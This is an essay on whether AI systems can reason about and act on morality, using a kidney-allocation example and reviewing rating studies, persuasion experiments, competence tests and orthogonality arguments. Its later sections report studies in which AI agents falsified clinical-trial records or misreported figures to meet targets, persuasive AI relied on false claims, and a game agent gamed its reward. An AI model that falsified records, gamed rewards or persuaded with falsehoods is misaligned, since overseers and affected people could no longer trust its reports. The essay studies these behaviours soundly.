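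Researchers could make a model more independent by removing every discussion of sacrificing one person to save several from its training data. They could then ask it about the footbridge case. If it condemned the push anyway, it would not be repeating those discussions. But it would still have learned from the rest of human writing how people feel about violence, so a sceptic like Singer might remain unconvinced.

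### Whether a machine could have a new moral idea

If a machine can only repeat human intuitions, it can't revise them much better than people can. But new moral ideas usually build on older ones. In 1975 a group of women at Cornell University chose the term "sexual harassment" for something that many women had experienced but struggled to describe or protest against. The new concept combined old ideas, such as coercion and unfairness, and women could check it against their own experience.

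A machine could plausibly do something similar. It might read ten thousand transplant files and find that patients who move house often lose kidney offers, as Patient B did, because letters don't reach them. It might then propose that hospitals owe these patients credit for the time they lost. Perhaps no committee has thought of this, but committee members could understand the proposal, look for objections and ask the patients concerned.

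The more a new moral idea departs from what people already believe, the less they can use their own judgements to check it. If a machine concluded that 20 more years of life are worth no more to a patient than 12, almost everyone would reject the conclusion, whether it was a profound discovery or a mistake.

One partial test of a moral idea is whether people judge it wiser than their own. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about what an AI system should pay attention to when it answers divisive questions, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. Participants then judged which of two values was wiser in that situation. The values of women who had themselves sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, although nobody had labelled them as experts. Researchers could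 add a machine's proposals to the comparison without saying where they came from. If people kept judging these proposals wiser than their own, that would be some evidence of moral improvement, unless they preferred them only because they were better written.

Another approach is to learn from how morality has changed. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gathers texts from 1221 to 2022 and trains two language models on the texts of each of nine centuries, to stand in for the people of the time. It uses over 5,000 questions to describe each model's values as 19 numbers. An algorithm that learns from these models then faces three challenges: keeping up with values as they change, predicting the values of later centuries, and influencing a simulated society that is also influencing it.

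In the prediction challenge, the algorithm scores well if its values point in the same direction as those of later centuries, with the most distant centuries weighted more heavily. This score measures progress, as Qiu and colleagues say it does, only if later values are better. An algorithm that correctly predicted a moral decline would score just as well. Trends can also reverse. Qiu and colleagues found that religion was most prominent in texts of the 16th century and declined sharply after the 17th, so anyone extending the earlier trend would have predicted an increasingly religious future.

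The historical models are also imperfect simulations of the past, because they are versions of Llama 3, which was trained on modern text before any text from the 13th century. A "medieval" model may therefore contain information about how moral beliefs later changed.

A better test would assess an algorithm's reasons as well as its predictions. People gave up many old views because someone showed them that a factual belief was false, or that they were making an exception for themselves. An algorithm that could find such mistakes in the views people held in 1700, without knowing what people came to think later, would have learned something about moral reasoning and not just which way opinion was moving.

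### Philosophical ability might lag behind

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about the philosophy of AI, worries that machines may become superhuman at most things and still be poor at philosophy. He sees no clear reason why philosophical ability must come with the other abilities, and compares this to image generators that could draw a convincing person with badly deformed hands.

Developers can train a model much more easily on tasks where they can tell good answers from bad ones. AI systems can now prove many new mathematical results in a form that a computer can check, but no program can check whether a new moral principle is true. If AI systems' philosophical ability lags for this reason, they could give people powerful new technologies and new means of persuasion long before they could help anyone work out how to use them well.

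A common reply is that people can hand moral questions to a machine without solving metaethics first. Suppose a machine reliably does what its user intends, and she tells it to find out what is right and act on it. She would want it to correct her mistakes and consider ideas she has never heard of, not just follow her current views, so a machine that did what she intended would do the same. If it is at least as good at metaethics as she is, she loses nothing by handing over the work. This argument is close to Bostrom's proposal to delegate evaluation.

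But the reply assumes that the machine has the ability Wei Dai doubts. A machine can fully understand that its user wants the right answer, try sincerely to find it and still fail, just as a loyal assistant can fail to prove a theorem. The user may not notice, because a poor philosophical argument can be fluent and hard to fault. The plan also relies on having the right user, and on no weaker system having talked her into something absurd before she gives the instruction.

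If the important decisions can wait, a machine only as good as human philosophers could work through moral problems much faster than they have, and people could examine its arguments as it produced them. Otherwise, it matters a great deal whether machines get good at philosophy before or after they get good at everything else.

Researchers can test some philosophical abilities without knowing which moral theory is true. They could train a model only on texts from before 1984, describe the claims about population that Parfit examined that year, and see whether it discovers that they conflict. Philosophers and theorem provers have found gaps in Gewirth's original argument, so researchers could also give the model that argument and count how many of those gaps it finds. They could check its answers in both tests, because people can verify an inconsistency or a missing premise once it has been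 pointed out. A model that did well would be good at criticising moral theories. It might still be bad at judging which of the theories that survive criticism is right, and researchers would have no answer key for testing that.

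## Explaining a verdict, and how people rate machine explanations

Patient B will want to know why the kidney went to someone else. A good explanation would give him reasons that are true, that support the verdict, and that the committee actually used to decide. Researchers have no answer key for such explanations, so they usually show participants one answer from a person and one from a machine and ask which is better. Participants often prefer the machine's answer, and journalists have reported such results as evidence that AI reasons better than people about ethics.

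### The moral Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test that a computer passes if judges who question it can't tell its answers from a person's. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted it to ethics in 2000. A machine passes their moral Turing test if judges can't tell its conversation about morality from a person's. They noted that a machine could fail because its answers were noticeably better, so they suggested a comparative version. In that version, judges say whose answers are more moral, and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the person.

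The comparative test has problems too. A machine can pass it by beating a poor opponent, and it only has to impress the judges. If the judges all thought that drinkers deserve their illnesses, a machine whose answer matched their view might beat a person who pointed out their mistake.

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) tried a simplified form of both tests on GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful model. They wrote short descriptions of ten bad acts. Five broke moral rules, such as robbing someone at gunpoint for drug money, and five broke only conventions, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. They asked 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course to explain in a few sentences why each act was or wasn't wrong. For each act, they chose the best student answer but used GPT-4's first answer. A representative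 sample of 286 American adults then compared the two answers on ten qualities, without knowing that a machine had written one of them.

The participants preferred GPT-4's answers on seven of the ten qualities, including intelligence, fairness and trustworthiness. The differences in compassion, emotion and bias were not significant. The overall effect size was large (r = 0.64), but in this kind of statistical test r can be high when most participants lean the same way, even if each leans only slightly. The median score was 1.4 on a scale from −10 (preferring the student's answer in every pair) to 10 (preferring GPT-4's in every pair). Someone who chose GPT-4 six times and the student four times would score 2.

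Aharoni and colleagues then revealed that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair, and asked participants to identify it. About 80% were right more than half the time, so GPT-4 failed the original test, though it had passed the comparative one. Its answers may have stood out because they were better, as Allen, Varner and Zinser had feared. But participants most often mentioned differences in word choice and length, and GPT-4's answers were about 25% longer on average.

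The acts were also easy to judge. People don't need help to see that armed robbery is wrong, so the participants were mostly comparing explanations of verdicts they already accepted. A machine could explain such verdicts well and still be no help to a committee that doesn't know which patient to choose.

### Advice compared with a professional's

Other researchers have used harder questions and compared machines with more skilled people. In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) took 50 questions from ten advice columns and showed each of 404 participants one question with the columnist's answer and ChatGPT's. The participants found ChatGPT's advice more balanced, complete and empathetic.

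In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. They asked 900 people to rate the advice each gave on 50 dilemmas. The raters found GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about as nuanced. In a separate study, people rated a GPT model's explanations slightly above those of ordinary people.

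The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* turned this into a much stronger claim. Dillion and colleagues measured perceived expertise, and Appiah was the only expert. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged caution about such findings in Scientific American because the column's questions are so difficult. He has a point, since raters who don't know the right answer will struggle to tell which adviser has found it.

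Some of the columns may also have been in GPT-4o's training data, along with Appiah's replies. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) avoided this in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* by using 20 columns published after GPT-4's release. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's earlier replies as a model of his style, to make raters less likely to choose on style alone. They also recruited people who might notice mistakes that most raters would miss. For their first study, besides 100 people from an online panel, they invited 69 business students at the Wharton School and 18 experts (academics, pastors and a rabbi).

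Some participants rated single pieces of advice for usefulness on a seven-point scale, without knowing who wrote them. GPT-4's average was 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, a difference that chance could easily produce. Others saw both pieces of advice and chose the more useful one. They chose GPT-4's 57% of the time overall, a small but statistically significant preference.

| Who chose | Share of choices favouring GPT-4 |
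|---|---|
| Online panel | 59.6% |
| Experts | 55.5% |
| Business students | 51.3% |

Only the online panel's preference was statistically significant on its own. The comparison included only 11 experts, so the results are consistent with experts in general choosing GPT-4's advice anywhere from about a third to three-quarters of the time. The experts gave no sign of noticing flaws in the advice that everyone else had missed, but there were too few of them to show that GPT-4's advice was as good as Appiah's.

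Appiah's own explanation, which Terwiesch relayed in Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?*, is that the AI is persuasive and has found a "cultural average" through its broad training. If so, raters may like its advice because it resembles what they already think.

All these models are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Newer models probably write at least as well, but higher ratings would still be limited evidence of better moral reasoning, for the same reasons.

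### Knowing who wrote the answer

People's ratings also depend on who they think wrote the answer. In their main study, Meincke and colleagues randomly assigned 642 people to three groups and used the same 20 dilemmas.

| What participants saw | Share of choices favouring AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their authors | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their authors | 53.7% |

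The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% could reflect people warming to the machine after reading its advice, a change in the question, or both. The first group said whose advice they would prefer to receive, while the others said which advice was more useful. The difference between the last two groups is easier to interpret because they read identical advice and answered the same question. Revealing who wrote the advice lowered the machine's share by about 7 percentage points.

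In four of the dilemmas, people who had read the advice were less likely to choose the machine than people who had seen only the dilemma. These dilemmas were less emotional than the rest, and one was about moving unattended beach gear. Appiah said clearly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract. People apparently don't always prefer a survey of the considerations to a straight answer.

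In *A moral Turing test*, a study with a Google DeepMind co-author, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) looked more closely at what people believe about where an answer comes from. They collected responses to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two GPT-3.5 models from 2022. The scenarios included the trolley and footbridge cases and some choices with no moral stakes. Another 153 people then read the answers, guessed whether a person or a machine had written each one, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification. They earned a small bonus for each correct guess.

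The participants identified the source correctly 64% of the time for the older model and 71% for the newer one, where guessing would give 50%. They agreed more with the human answers when the choice had no moral stakes, and more with the models' answers in "personal" dilemmas like the footbridge, though the second difference wasn't significant for the older model. Garcia and colleagues averaged agreement with the verdict and agreement with the justification, so these scores don't show whether the humans or the models gave better explanations.

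Participants agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written, whether or not one had. This might be prejudice against machines, or participants might have guessed that an answer came from a machine because they found it cold or wrong. The Wharton result is better evidence of prejudice, because Meincke and colleagues decided at random which participants were told who had written the answers.

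Participants in Garcia and colleagues' study also tended to reject answers that weighed costs against benefits, perhaps because they expected machines to reason that way. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes research in which people did expect this, and trusted AI less when it gave utilitarian advice. Yet neither GPT-3.5 model was more utilitarian than the human respondents, and the newer one was less so in the personal dilemmas.

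### Being convincing and being right

Hiding the author removes one source of bias, but raters can still respond to an answer's length, fluency and tone. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes their result to style. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their participants judged the content and the writing together. Researchers could separate content from style by having one editor rewrite the machine's and the person's answers at the same length and in the same voice. If raters no longer scored the machine's answer higher, its reasons were probably no better than the person's.

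Giving reasons may make little difference to whether people take moral advice. *Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 participants, reports that people accepted advice with an ethical justification no more readily than advice without one, whether they thought the advice came from a chatbot or from a human moral adviser.

Research on persuasion provides the best evidence that convincing people differs from being right. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with ordinary people, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are much newer than the models in the rating studies. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation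 with a persuader.

The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, and AI raised it by a further 4.6 points. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI system gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional canvassers.

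Hackenburg and colleagues checked the accuracy of the persuaders' claims separately. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so false claims apparently helped too. Participants hardly noticed the false claims, as their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

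The researchers also limited AI to short messages at human speed, which cut its average from about 37 claims per conversation to 12. It was then only as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching. This supports the idea that AI is more persuasive because it gives people more information, but the limit also changed the length and timing of the messages.

These conversations were about public policy and charity, and nobody has shown that moral explanations work in exactly the same way. Still, a kidney committee has reason to be careful. If one explanation gives twelve reasons for choosing A and another gives four reasons for choosing B, the committee may find the first more persuasive even if several of the twelve reasons are false.

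A convincing explanation is evidence for a verdict only to the extent that the machine would have been less convincing if the verdict were wrong. Suppose a machine's explanations convince people 90% of the time when its verdict is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. If people initially thought a verdict had a 50% chance of being right, a convincing explanation should raise their estimate to only 53%. A more persuasive machine might convince them 99% of the time in both cases, and then a convincing explanation should not change their estimate at all.

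A committee could estimate this by having the machine argue for patient A to half its members and for patient B to the other half. If both halves find the explanation they heard excellent, the members shouldn't treat their admiration as a reason to choose either patient.

People may judge explanations better when they have time to check them. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the policy experiments again five to ten months later. Among those who responded, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The drop doesn't show that the arguments were bad, because people forget good arguments too, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

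### Performance and competence

Ratings don't show whether a machine's moral answers depend on the right considerations, so some researchers want to test for this. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas, Bridgers and colleagues call it moral competence and distinguish it from moral performance. The studies of advice measured performance as raters perceived it.

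The difference matters in practice because a model that has only learned which answers people approve of may fail when a new case merely resembles a familiar one. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author of the paper, explained its argument to his university's news service, UAB Reporter (2026). He and his colleagues think competence is likely the best evidence that a model will perform reliably across many situations. They describe three difficulties in testing for competence.

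A model can imitate moral reasoning without doing any. Its training data probably include most published moral dilemmas and discussions of them, so it may give a good explanation of the trolley problem from memory. Haas and colleagues therefore want researchers to write new cases in which the familiar answer would be wrong.

In one of their examples, artificial insemination makes a man the half-brother of the child he is raising as a father. This could happen if, for instance, he was infertile and his father donated sperm. A description of the case sounds like incest because it mentions a man, his son's wife and their baby. But nobody has sex with a relative, and the baby's genetic parents aren't related by blood, so the main objections to incest don't apply. A model that condemned the arrangement as incest would probably be responding to the wording. It could still list relevant worries,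 such as whether the wife felt under pressure to accept her father-in-law's offer.

One case isn't enough, because a model that approved of every fertility treatment would also avoid the mistake. Researchers could add a second case in which the donor is the woman's father. Here too, nobody has sex with a relative, but the baby's genetic parents are closely related, which greatly increases the risk of inherited disease. A competent model should raise that objection only in the second case. Researchers have to keep writing new cases, because later models may learn the answers to published ones in training.

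Another difficulty is that moral judgements depend on many features of a situation. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but it may be fine if you are planning a surprise party. It makes no difference whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday. Haas and colleagues propose test questions in which researchers can vary details, some morally relevant and others not. They would also ask each question in several wordings and formats, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question when asked to reply briefly in their own words instead of choosing from a list.

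A hospital could use the same method to check a machine's explanations. Suppose the machine explains 100 kidney verdicts by saying that the chosen patient would gain more years of life. The hospital swaps the two patients' life-year estimates in each pair, changes nothing else and asks again. If the machine keeps its original choice in 40 pairs, something other than life-years decided those 40. Raters who saw only the original explanations could not have known this. Kierans and colleagues make a related point about benchmarks such as *MoReBench*, which can reward a model for listing a consideration that plays no part in its reasoning.

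A simple flowchart that compared life-years would still pass this kind of test if only the estimates and the day of the week varied, because its verdict would change with the estimates and ignore the day. It would fail when something its designers hadn't thought of became relevant, like the letter that went to Patient B's old address. The tests therefore need to include details the designers didn't anticipate, and somebody has to decide which of those details should affect the verdict.

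The remaining difficulty is that moral norms vary between cultures and areas of life. May and his co-authors don't think a clever test can solve this, and suggest that the world may need a joint effort to develop tests for particular cultures. Such tests could show whether a model understands what a community cares about and can reason from it, but not which community is right when two disagree.

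May doesn't believe that current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. But if researchers don't yet have adequate tests for it, they also lack good evidence that current systems don't have this competence. Brittle answers are some evidence of incompetence, but people's answers can be brittle too.

### Whether people would pass the same tests

Haas and colleagues want tests designed around machines' weaknesses, while older tests looked for human biases. A fair comparison would give both kinds of test to people and machines, and people would probably fail some of them. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) point out in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* that people can contradict themselves when someone describes the same issue differently. Even philosophers changed their ratings of the trolley case depending on which case came first.

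People also have trouble explaining their verdicts about incest. In 2000 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues told students about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using two kinds of contraception. Most of the students condemned it, and many held to their verdict after the interviewer had answered the reasons they gave, so the verdict seems not to have depended on those reasons. Later researchers have questioned whether the students believed that the siblings would come to no harm. If they didn't, their reasons may have been better than they seemed.

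People also learn most of their moral explanations from others. A doctor may have learned from a textbook why the waiting list matters, and she may repeat the textbook's words to Patient B. That doesn't make her incompetent if she can tell when the reason doesn't apply, such as when a patient joined the list years before he needed a kidney. Likewise, a machine's explanation shouldn't count against it merely because it came from human writing.

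A hospital might still reasonably demand more of a machine than of a doctor. If one doctor has a strange blind spot, her colleagues on the committee may notice it. If a hundred hospitals use the same model, they all share its blind spots, and their committees may not know where to look for them. But a model is easier to test thoroughly than a doctor.

Some people might also do well on the tests without being good. A psychopath, for example, might explain perfectly why robbery is wrong and still rob someone. Aharoni and colleagues note that GPT-4 could distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention, but that criminal psychopaths can too.

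## Acting on a moral judgement

A committee member can conclude that Patient B ought to get the kidney and then vote for Patient A because A's brother is shouting in the corridor. Similarly, a machine could answer moral questions better than anyone and still behave worse than most people. How likely that is depends on how moral judgements are connected to motivation, which philosophers dispute, and on how machines acquire their goals.

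### Whether moral judgements motivate

Motivational internalism is the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily carries some motivation to act on it. If a member says that B ought to get the kidney but has no inclination to bring this about, an internalist will doubt that she really thinks so. Externalists hold that judgement and motivation are separate, so she will act on her judgement only if she also has a suitable desire, such as wanting to do what is right.

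The philosopher Michael Smith defends a form of internalism by pointing out that when good people change their minds about what is right, their motivation usually changes too. A member who switches from A to B also starts wanting B to get the kidney. Externalists can reply that she wanted to do the right thing all along and has now learned what it is. Smith thinks this reply gives good people the wrong motive, because they would care more about doing right than about the patients.

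Externalists appeal to the amoralist, who understands morality but doesn't care about it. Internalists usually answer that the amoralist isn't making real moral judgements. Hare suggested that such a person uses "ought" as if in quotation marks, to report what other people think. Many internalists hold the weaker view that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. The dispute is unsettled. Dung reports in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that 41% of the metaethicists in the 2020 PhilPapers survey leaned towards internalism and 45% towards externalism.

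Even the strong version of internalism implies only that people have some motivation to do what they think is right, and fear of A's brother could outweigh that motivation.

### Intelligence and final goals

After his claim about moral thinking, Bostrom warns about the motivations that designers give a superintelligence. He thinks someone could build one whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible. In 2012 he used the term "orthogonality thesis" for the general idea that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake.

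Bostrom also argues that a superintelligence with a clear top goal would normally keep it. Suppose a machine's only goal is to maximise the number of transplants, and it works out that it ought to care about fairness as well. It could expect to carry out fewer transplants if it adopted that second goal, so its present goal gives it a reason not to. A friendly machine would stay friendly for the same reason, which is why Bostrom thinks so much depends on the goal a machine starts with.

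Bostrom's 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will* mostly defends the orthogonality thesis against objections. One objection is that a more intelligent machine would have more accurate moral beliefs, and that these beliefs would motivate it. Bostrom can reply, following Hume, that beliefs never motivate without a desire. He adds that a stronger desire might always override the moral beliefs, or that a machine might be too alien to have anything like beliefs and desires. The blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012) objects that the last reply assumes such a machine could pursue any goal, which is what Bostrom needed to show.

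Bostrom's argument is weakest where it assumes a definite top goal. He grants that people may not have one, because they have competing drives and ideals, and that his reasoning then needn't apply to them. A machine trained on human writing might also lack one. The orthogonality thesis is also only about what is possible, so it doesn't establish how likely a bad goal is.

### Dung's defence

Dung defends the view that a superintelligence could have bad goals. One objection draws on Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, a highly intelligent system would tend to be good at moral reasoning too. Dung can accept this, because the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals, not from moral reasoning. A machine might reason very well about ethics and still have no interest in acting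 on its conclusions.

The other objection comes from Olle Häggström, who combines the claims that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence could know them, and that strong internalism is true. Together these seem to imply that a superintelligence would be motivated to do what is right. Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about how clever machines will behave. If a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, an internalist would conclude that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

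This answer works, but it has an odd consequence for Bostrom's conditional. If strong internalism is true, a machine with no moral motivation can't make moral judgements. It could still predict which judgements are correct, and a committee could use its predictions, but the machine would be doing ethics only in a thin sense.

Dung also offers some evidence from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns behaviour that earns a numerical reward. Developers can train systems to pursue very different rewards, including silly ones. A game-playing system may become very good at collecting points by moving in circles, without ever playing the game as its designers intended. Dung takes this to show that skill and goals are independent in current systems.

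This is the weakest part of his case, because a video game requires only a narrow skill. Dung leaves open whether just any reward could train a system to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems. Perhaps a system can learn to work well with people on thousands of different tasks only if its rewards also favour some cooperation. If so, intelligence and goals would be linked in the systems people are likely to build, even if a brilliant paperclip maximiser remained possible.

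### Petersen's counterargument

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that ethics could get a foothold earlier, while a machine is still working out what its final goal is. His argument has roughly six steps:

1. Nobody can write out a complex goal in full. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper. "Get the most benefit from each kidney" leaves open whether a year in constant pain counts as much as a year in good health.
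2. The machine therefore has to learn the details of its goal.
3. To learn them, it needs a standard of correctness. If the standard were a further goal, that would be its real final goal, and the problem would start again. Petersen proposes coherence instead, which is how well the machine's possible goals fit with each other and with its beliefs.
4. Coherence has to extend over time. Parfit imagined someone who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. As Sharon Street points out, such a person might book a painful operation for a Tuesday to save on anaesthetic. But she would know that on the day she will want to cancel, so she would have to plot against her future self.
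5. Software can split into copies and change drastically, so there is no sharp line between a machine's future self and a separate successor. Petersen thinks the same holds in the other direction, between the machine and the designers whose purposes it carries on, and then between those designers and other people.
6. A machine that looks for coherence among everyone's goals is reasoning ethically, or very nearly.

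Petersen gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. That estimate is reasonable for an argument with six steps. If each step had an 82% chance of being right, given the ones before it, the chance that all six were right would be about 30%.

The fifth step is the hardest to accept. A machine may have to find out what its designers wanted in order to understand its instructions, but it doesn't follow that it must want the same things. People who learn that evolution shaped them to have descendants can still use contraception. Petersen needs this step because he grants that an agent with thoroughly coherent goals could still be as cruel as Caligula.

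Petersen also concedes that his argument doesn't cover simple goals. Engineers might specify a paperclip exactly, down to the alloy and the dimensions, and a superintelligence built to make it would have nothing to learn about its goal. The word "learn" is also a problem, because developers train a language model by adjusting it until its outputs score better, and it could acquire a goal this way without ever reasoning about whether to have it.

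### How ethics professors behave

Ethics professors spend their careers reasoning about what people ought to do, so their behaviour is a rough test of whether such reasoning improves conduct. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared 198 ethics professors with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked the professors about eight issues, including voting, giving to charity and keeping in touch with one's mother. They also observed some behaviour directly, for instance by sending emails that seemed to come from students and counting the replies.

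The ethicists didn't behave clearly better than both other groups on any issue, though they had stricter views on some. For example, 60% of them rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the other professors. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, which was not significantly different from the other groups' rates.

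The finding on meat is better evidence about the gap between judgement and conduct than the overall result. If ethicists behave no better than their colleagues, this could be because their moral judgements are no better. But on meat they held a stricter view and apparently didn't act on it much. Still, some may have thought eating meat is only slightly bad, and a question about a single dinner is a crude measure of eating habits.

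Moral argument can still have a modest effect on what people do, at least for a while and when the better choice is readily available. In a later experiment, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students to a class on either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. Among students whose campus food receipts the researchers could obtain, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% after the class on meat and stayed at 52% after the class on charity.

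### What models judge and what they do

Benedict Brady's Philosophy Bench (2026) tests how models respond to 100 everyday dilemmas. In one, a doctor tries to get a child into a cancer study by bypassing the protocol. According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of requests that would violate a deontological principle, while Grok 4.2 carried out requests that other models refused. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its behaviour the most when its standing instructions were to favour duties or outcomes.

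Three models scored the answers by majority vote, and all three came from families that the benchmark compares. If they share a mistaken idea of what duty requires, voting won't correct it. Refusing isn't always better conduct, since a consequentialist will think some of these rules ought to be broken. The results also can't show whether a model acted against its own judgement. A model that helps the doctor may judge that helping is right, or its judgement may have no effect on what it does.

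*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the gap between knowing and doing widens sharply when models act as autonomous agents. Some of the evidence comes from *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 models, several of them released in 2026, in 40 simulated workplaces. Each agent had rules to follow and a performance target that conflicted with them. In one scenario, an agent had to recruit 50 eligible patients a day for a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified, and one model falsified records to reach 50.

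A panel of four models decided which runs contained intentional violations. The researchers then checked whether each model, when acting as a judge, also considered its own violations unethical. The table gives five of the results.

| Model | Runs with intentional violations | Share of those runs the model itself judged unethical |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 62.8% | 93.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 43.8% | 88.6% |
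| GPT-5.5 | 21.2% | 82.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.2% | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | No such runs |

The models condemned 247 of their 298 violations, or 83%. Grok had the most misconduct, though it recognised nearly all of it. Newer models weren't reliably better. Li and colleagues compared nine product families across generations, and the rate of violations rose in four and fell in five. The rate also depended heavily on the setting. Agents checking whether experimental data met a statistical threshold committed violations in 67% of runs when preparing a journal submission, but in under 5% when preparing a grant renewal.

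These figures don't show that the models thought they were acting wrongly at the time. As judges, they saw the complete record and instructions for rating misconduct, which made misconduct much easier to recognise. No human checked the panel's scores. But a hospital that gave a machine a target for transplant survival would put it under the same kind of pressure, and the hospital couldn't assume the machine would keep accurate records just because it gave good answers about honesty.

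In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) compared judgement and action more directly by giving small open models the same scenario in two separate sessions. In one session, the model decided what a person in the situation ought to do, and in the other it chose as that person. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital that will get a bonus if it reports an average emergency wait below 30 minutes, but the true figure is 38. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct judged that Dana should report the true figure, but when it acted as Dana it reported a false one in 20 of 32 trials.

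In 19% of the scenarios where this model broke the norm at least some of the time, it usually took the action it had judged wrong. Even without the incentive, the rate in matching scenarios was 10%, perhaps partly because the model could reason before judging but had to act immediately. The difference between the two rates was only just distinguishable from chance. A finer measure, based on the probability the model gave to each option, showed a clearer effect of about 5 percentage points.

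Two other models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3, from the research institute Ai2, started from the same pretrained model but were then trained differently. Across 586 scenarios, incentives widened the gap between judgement and action by 2.8 points in Meta's model and by a negligible 0.1 in Tulu 3. This bears on Bostrom's thesis, because two models that had learned the same things from human writing could still differ in how far they acted on their judgements. A direct order to break the norm had a much larger effect than incentives, moving each model's choices by about 60 points.

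Reblitz-Richardson also found that Meta's model and OLMo-3 acted more in line with their judgements if they first reasoned about what was at stake. But in scenarios where following a written rule would harm someone who wasn't present, reasoning made OLMo-3 more likely to follow the rule. If the hospital's rule treats an unanswered kidney offer as a refusal, a machine that reasoned first might be more likely to apply it to Patient B, even though the letter went to his old address.

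## The objection that ethics is not puzzle-solving

If Sparrow is right in *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), a machine could notice everything that mattered in the two patients' files, weigh it well, give the losing patient a clear explanation and send the kidney to the right person, all without doing any ethics. He thinks people who hope to build such a machine mistake finding the answer, which is one part of ethics, for the whole of it.

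Critics of puzzle-solving in ethics say that moral problems are unlike crosswords. A crossword is the same puzzle for everyone, its solution is equally good whoever finds it, and someone who copies the solution has all of it. The critics say that a moral problem belongs to the person who has to act, that the weight of moral advice depends on who gives it, and that someone who merely copies a moral answer lacks most of what matters.

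Sparrow's objection doesn't depend on ethics being a matter of opinion. He thinks a person can't make her decision correct just by approving of it, and that nobody would struggle with a dilemma if every choice were as good as any other. So he can accept that one of the two patients ought to get the kidney.

### Whose problem it is

In 1965 the philosopher Peter Winch gave an influential example from Herman Melville's *Billy Budd*, which is set on a British warship soon after the mutinies of 1797. A petty officer falsely accuses Billy, a young sailor, of plotting a mutiny. Billy stammers and can't answer, so he hits the man, who dies. Captain Vere believes that Billy is innocent before God but that naval law requires his death. He persuades the court to convict, and Billy hangs.

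Winch imagined himself in Vere's place and concluded that he would have found it morally impossible to condemn Billy. But he didn't conclude that Vere had acted wrongly. He thought that two people in the same situation could both be right, even if one judged that he must do something and the other that he must not.

This conflicts with Hare's rule that people must judge relevantly similar actions alike. Hare's defenders can reply that the agent's character is one of the relevant features. If so, a machine could take it into account, and advise Vere to convict and Winch to acquit. Winch would object that he doesn't decide by looking up facts about his own character. He considers Billy, finds that he can't convict him, and so learns something about himself. That seems true of how people decide, but someone who knows Winch well could still work out what he will find.

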